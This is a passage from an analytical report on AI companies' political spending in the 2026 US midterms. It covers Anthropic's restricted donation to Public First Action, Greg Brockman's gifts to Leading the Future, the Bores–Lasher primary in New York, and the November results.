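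If Public First Action kept to Anthropic's terms, all of these transfers came from other donors, who remain anonymous. Transformer criticised this secrecy in April, pointing out that a group campaigning for transparency from AI companies was hiding who paid for its election work. Because the donors are anonymous, outsiders also cannot check whether the group has kept the restricted money separate.

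If the half-of-spending rule applies to the $24.3 million in transfers, Public First Action would have to spend more than that on other work in the same tax year. Anthropic's $40 million could cover that spending, but so could money from other donors, if the group raised as much as it said. Without the group's accounts, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's gifts affected the limit.

### The "paper tiger" verdict

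Transformer concluded in April that the group might be "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". At the time, the network's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. Carson had told the New York Times in February that his group had raised nearly $50 million, but a spokesperson would not tell Transformer which part of the network he meant or how much of the money could go to elections. If $20 million of the $50 million came from Anthropic, a large part of the total could not be spent on campaigns.

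Later figures make the verdict look too harsh. Carson told Axios in April that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash. By 30 June the group claimed $80 million or more. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so other donors must have supplied more than $60 million. Some of those donors may have attached restrictions, and the 50% reading would limit election work to just under $40 million if the nonprofit raised and spent $80 million. Even so, that was far more money for election work than Transformer had reason to expect. Anthropic's July gift would bring the total above $100 million, but none of that gift could go directly to a campaign.

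The network's election spending is on the public record, unlike the $80 million. By 1 December its super PACs had reported spending $26.4 million for and against candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the industry side's spending at $27.9 million by 6 November. Transformer had changed its assessment before the election, with Hashim and Irwin writing in October that AI safety PACs had become "a major funding force".

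Transformer's point about available cash was better supported. At the end of June, Public First's three super PACs held a combined total of about $2.1 million, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, according to Axios. Public First's super PACs depended on the nonprofit to refill their accounts, and it could do so only with money from sources other than Anthropic.

Transformer also suggested that the confusion had helped the group. While people believed Anthropic was paying for campaigns, Public First looked like a credible rival to Leading the Future, and this could attract other donors and reassure politicians who wanted stricter rules. That is plausible for February and March, but it does not easily explain the $20 million the group said it raised in the last ten days of June, more than two months after the restriction became public. The organisers attributed those donations to anger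 at the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation, and Bores had lost his primary that same week.

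## The donation's place in AI companies' political spending

### OpenAI's policy and Brockman's money

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, gave nothing as a company, while its president, Greg Brockman, gave tens of millions of dollars in his own name.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the policy in a memo to staff on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane left employees free to support whomever they liked but said the company would not make similar donations any time soon. He told CNN that OpenAI would fund neither political action committees nor 501(c)(4) nonprofits because it wanted to keep control of its political spending. That reason has some force, because although a donor can attach conditions to a gift, as Anthropic did, the group's leaders still choose which politicians to help and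 write the advertisements.

Brockman and his wife, Anna, had by then given $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to a super PAC that supports President Trump. By May, OpenAI employees were pressing Lehane to clarify the company's links to Leading the Future. On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity", and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had "visibility into their operations". Unlike Lehane in February, the company did not mention 501(c)(4)s in its statement.

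Critics replied that the separation was nominal. Their best evidence came from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. In May he told a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later said that "the corporate funders all have a say". Lehane had also advised on setting up the network, and people in AI policy circles believe he picked Josh Vlasto as one of its two leaders. Neither side denied this when asked.

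Both organisations denied the rest. Leading the Future said no part of its network had ever received money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, but that would still mean a senior figure in the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's.

The two organisations' positions also changed in the same direction. OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI later endorsed SB 315 as well, after it had passed, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against one of its sponsors. OpenAI's influence could explain this, but so could the unpopularity of the industry's earlier position. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz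 had each given $25 million by then, twice as much as either of the Brockmans, and their firm has long opposed state AI laws.

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give a second $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, but the money never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten days after OpenAI's June statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the super PAC had become such a distraction. The public learned of this only on 30 September.

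Staff pressure is the usual explanation for Brockman's decision to back down. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) gives that explanation in its headline, and *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) attributes the decision "in part" to an internal revolt. But the payment was already overdue before the tense meeting with Lehane in May, so the employees may have turned Brockman's existing delay into a firm decision. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC.

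Brockman's experience supports Lehane's point about control. He said in May that he disagreed with some of Leading the Future's spending decisions, yet people held him and OpenAI responsible for them. The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total combines donations from AI companies with personal donations from their executives.

### Anthropic's other channels

Anthropic and its leaders soon had other ways to take part in politics, each able to do something the $20 million could not. On 3 April, the company registered a PAC called AnthroPAC. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), it would give to candidates of both parties, using voluntary staff contributions of up to $5,000 a person each year.

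AnthroPAC can donate directly to a candidate's campaign, which neither Public First Action's restricted funds nor any super PAC can do. Contribution limits keep it small; 4,000 employees would have to give the maximum to match the $20 million February donation. It is more useful to the company for building relationships with members of Congress than for advertising.

*Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported in July that Dario Amodei had used a different channel, giving $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC. A super PAC can tell people how to vote, and the ban on political contributions by federal contractors does not cover their employees' own gifts. Amodei's gift made up about a fifth of the $4.91 million that the super PAC had raised by the end of September. The super PAC passed most of its money to the network's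 two party arms, so some of his gift very probably paid for campaign advertisements.

The critics' objection to Brockman's giving therefore also applies to Anthropic. The company kept its own money out of elections while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, paid for election work by the same network. The arrangement is similar, although Amodei gave far less than Brockman.

Other employees of AI companies have also donated, and not always to the side their employers' leaders favour. Curi names an OpenAI researcher, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, among the donors to AI safety politics, and Brad Carson has said that Public First Action received money from employees of OpenAI and Google. A count of staff donations based on FEC filings would miss any made to the nonprofit.

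In October Anthropic was hiring someone to build a "presidential engagement program" for the 2028 election. According to the job description, as reported in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026), the new employee would offer policy education to candidates of both parties "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives for the talks and run the company's political funding programme. The plan also covers party platforms, conventions and the transition to a new administration.

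This channel gives Anthropic direct access to the people who may run the next government while they are still forming their views on AI. Public First Action could spend restricted money on educating the public, but in these meetings Anthropic would speak for itself. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen such formal engagement before and read it as an AI company's attempt at "shaping or staving off government regulation". Given the rules Anthropic has asked for, "shaping" fits it better than "staving off". Katie Harbath, the former Facebook policy official, saw an early effort to build relationships with whoever enters the White House in 2029.

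### The New York primary

The two networks fought each other at full strength in only one race, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future had chosen Alex Bores as its first target three months before Anthropic's donation, and the Public First network spent heavily to defend him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June.

Published totals for the race range from about $21 million to $27 million, partly because they count different groups. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, gives the highest total, adding $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety to $8 million from Leading the Future. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, counts only Public First on Bores's side, at about $15 million, against just over $8.1 million from Leading the Future.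 These add up to about $23 million, which, compared with Rogelberg's total, implies that other safety groups spent roughly $4 million. Sledge counts the same two networks as Stan but reports $21.3 million. His figure covers direct spending, such as on advertisements, so money that Public First passed to allied groups might explain why his total is lower than Stan's.

By any of these counts, Bores accounted for about half or more of the $26.4 million in election spending that the Public First network's super PACs reported for the whole cycle. Leading the Future's spending was less concentrated. The $8 million was about a third of the $23.5 million it had spent by the eve of the primary, according to an OpenSecrets tally cited by WYSU (2026).

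Neither side got what it wanted. Leading the Future had helped to defeat Bores, but the winner, Lasher, also favoured regulation. He too had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres. Dean Ball, a former Trump White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote on X that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Public First could not claim to have elected a champion of AI safety.

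The AI money probably did not decide the result. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks had helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. That may be right, but the millions spent supporting Bores could have produced the same rise.

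In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Both companies said they had not paid for any of the campaigning. Voters and candidates still associated them with the networks, which limits how much a company can protect its reputation by restricting a gift or letting an executive donate instead.

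### The November results

On 3 November Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press figures in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the cycle, according to a count from Molly White's tracker that Stan cites. That total probably includes spending by groups outside the two main networks, since Public First's super PACs accounted for only about a third of it.

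Two of Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million, the network's most on any competitive general election, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The network spent about $10 million on the general election in all, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end of the cycle. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

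The Democratic wave hurt Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First works with both parties, so its results also depended on how many of its candidates were Democrats. A Democrat who won in a strong year for the party might have won without an AI group's help.

Safe seats, by contrast, can inflate win rates, because a super PAC can give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that crypto and AI super PACs won the safe races, but most of their money in competitive races supported losers. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency group that Leading the Future copied, claimed success in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

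White's *Election results* defines a competitive race as one that forecasters rate as a toss-up or as leaning to one party, which excludes races rated likely or solid. Sledge, using independent race ratings, found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Most of their money had gone to primaries, where a win is weak evidence of how voters feel in November.

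Pete Ricketts's re-election in Nebraska shows why a single win is weak evidence that a group's spending worked. The Public First network could count his win as a success, but it spent only $262,625 supporting him, all of it in the primary. In the general election, Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million, about fifty times as much, against his opponent, Dan Osborn.

Even where a candidate's position on AI was well known, other issues probably mattered more. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but higher shares said the same of corruption and the cost of living. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

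Stan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The results are consistent with his remark if the aim was to win seats. It is harder to tell from them whether the money made politicians more careful, which was the main purpose of the Fairshake model.

Anthropic's donation is even harder to connect to any result. If Public First Action followed the donation's terms, none of the $20 million paid for campaigning in New York, Nebraska or anywhere else, and nobody outside the group can trace an indirect effect to a particular race.

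### The claim of a spending race

Rogelberg describes the New York contest as a "bidding war" between rival AI factions, but the order of events does not suggest that Anthropic's gift started one between the two laboratories. By 12 February, Leading the Future had been raising money for months and had already paid for advertisements against Bores. Its claimed fundraising total then grew by only about $15 million by the end of March, much less than if the industry had set out to match Anthropic.

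OpenAI did not make a corporate donation in response, and Brockman gave Leading the Future less than it had promised on his behalf. Curi wrote in October that the groups favouring faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected.

Election spending by safety groups and individual donors grew to $48 million by mid-October, according to figures given to Curi. Guardrails Alliance alone had raised $11.7 million through its super PAC and its nonprofit. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he did not want AI companies to repeat what the crypto industry had done in 2024. Public First's founders had given a similar reason for setting up their network. Anthropic's gift fits this pattern, since it was a large, early response to money the industry had already raised.

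Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. He did not think any of this would necessarily have happened without that support. The timing is consistent with his account, since Anthropic had given qualified support to a California safety bill in 2024. But states were writing AI laws for many reasons, and investors who opposed those laws would have had reason to organise even if Anthropic had stayed silent. His argument also concerns Anthropic's lobbying, not its donation.

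### The claim of political cover

Carson renewed his promise of political cover in June, saying in a release quoted by Axios that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Kovacevich thinks both networks were sending signals to other politicians, with Leading the Future threatening those who regulated without the industry's input and Public First promising to defend them.

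Congress had resisted the industry before anyone made that promise. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* credits the 2025 vote to a broad coalition that included 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. That December, the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the annual defence bill would not include a second attempt at preemption, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Public First was then only days old, and Anthropic made its donation two months later.

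The primaries gave mixed evidence about the political risk of supporting AI regulation. Bores received more protection than any other candidate and still lost, which might worry politicians considering similar positions. But Lasher won with a similar record and no large spending by AI groups on his behalf. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, campaigned against AI super PAC money and won a seat in the state senate. Both victories suggest that supporting regulation was less dangerous than Leading the Future wanted politicians to believe, whether or not they had a wealthy ally.

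The donation could still plausibly have given political cover to politicians who were undecided. A legislator who expects millions of dollars in attack ads has good reason to want help, and Eliosoff and other donors gave because they feared that industry money would silence candidates. Evidence of an effect would be a politician who avoided the subject before February, supported safeguards afterwards and named the promise of help as a reason. Bores, Lasher, Blackburn and Ricketts don't meet that test because they had all taken their positions before Anthropic donated.
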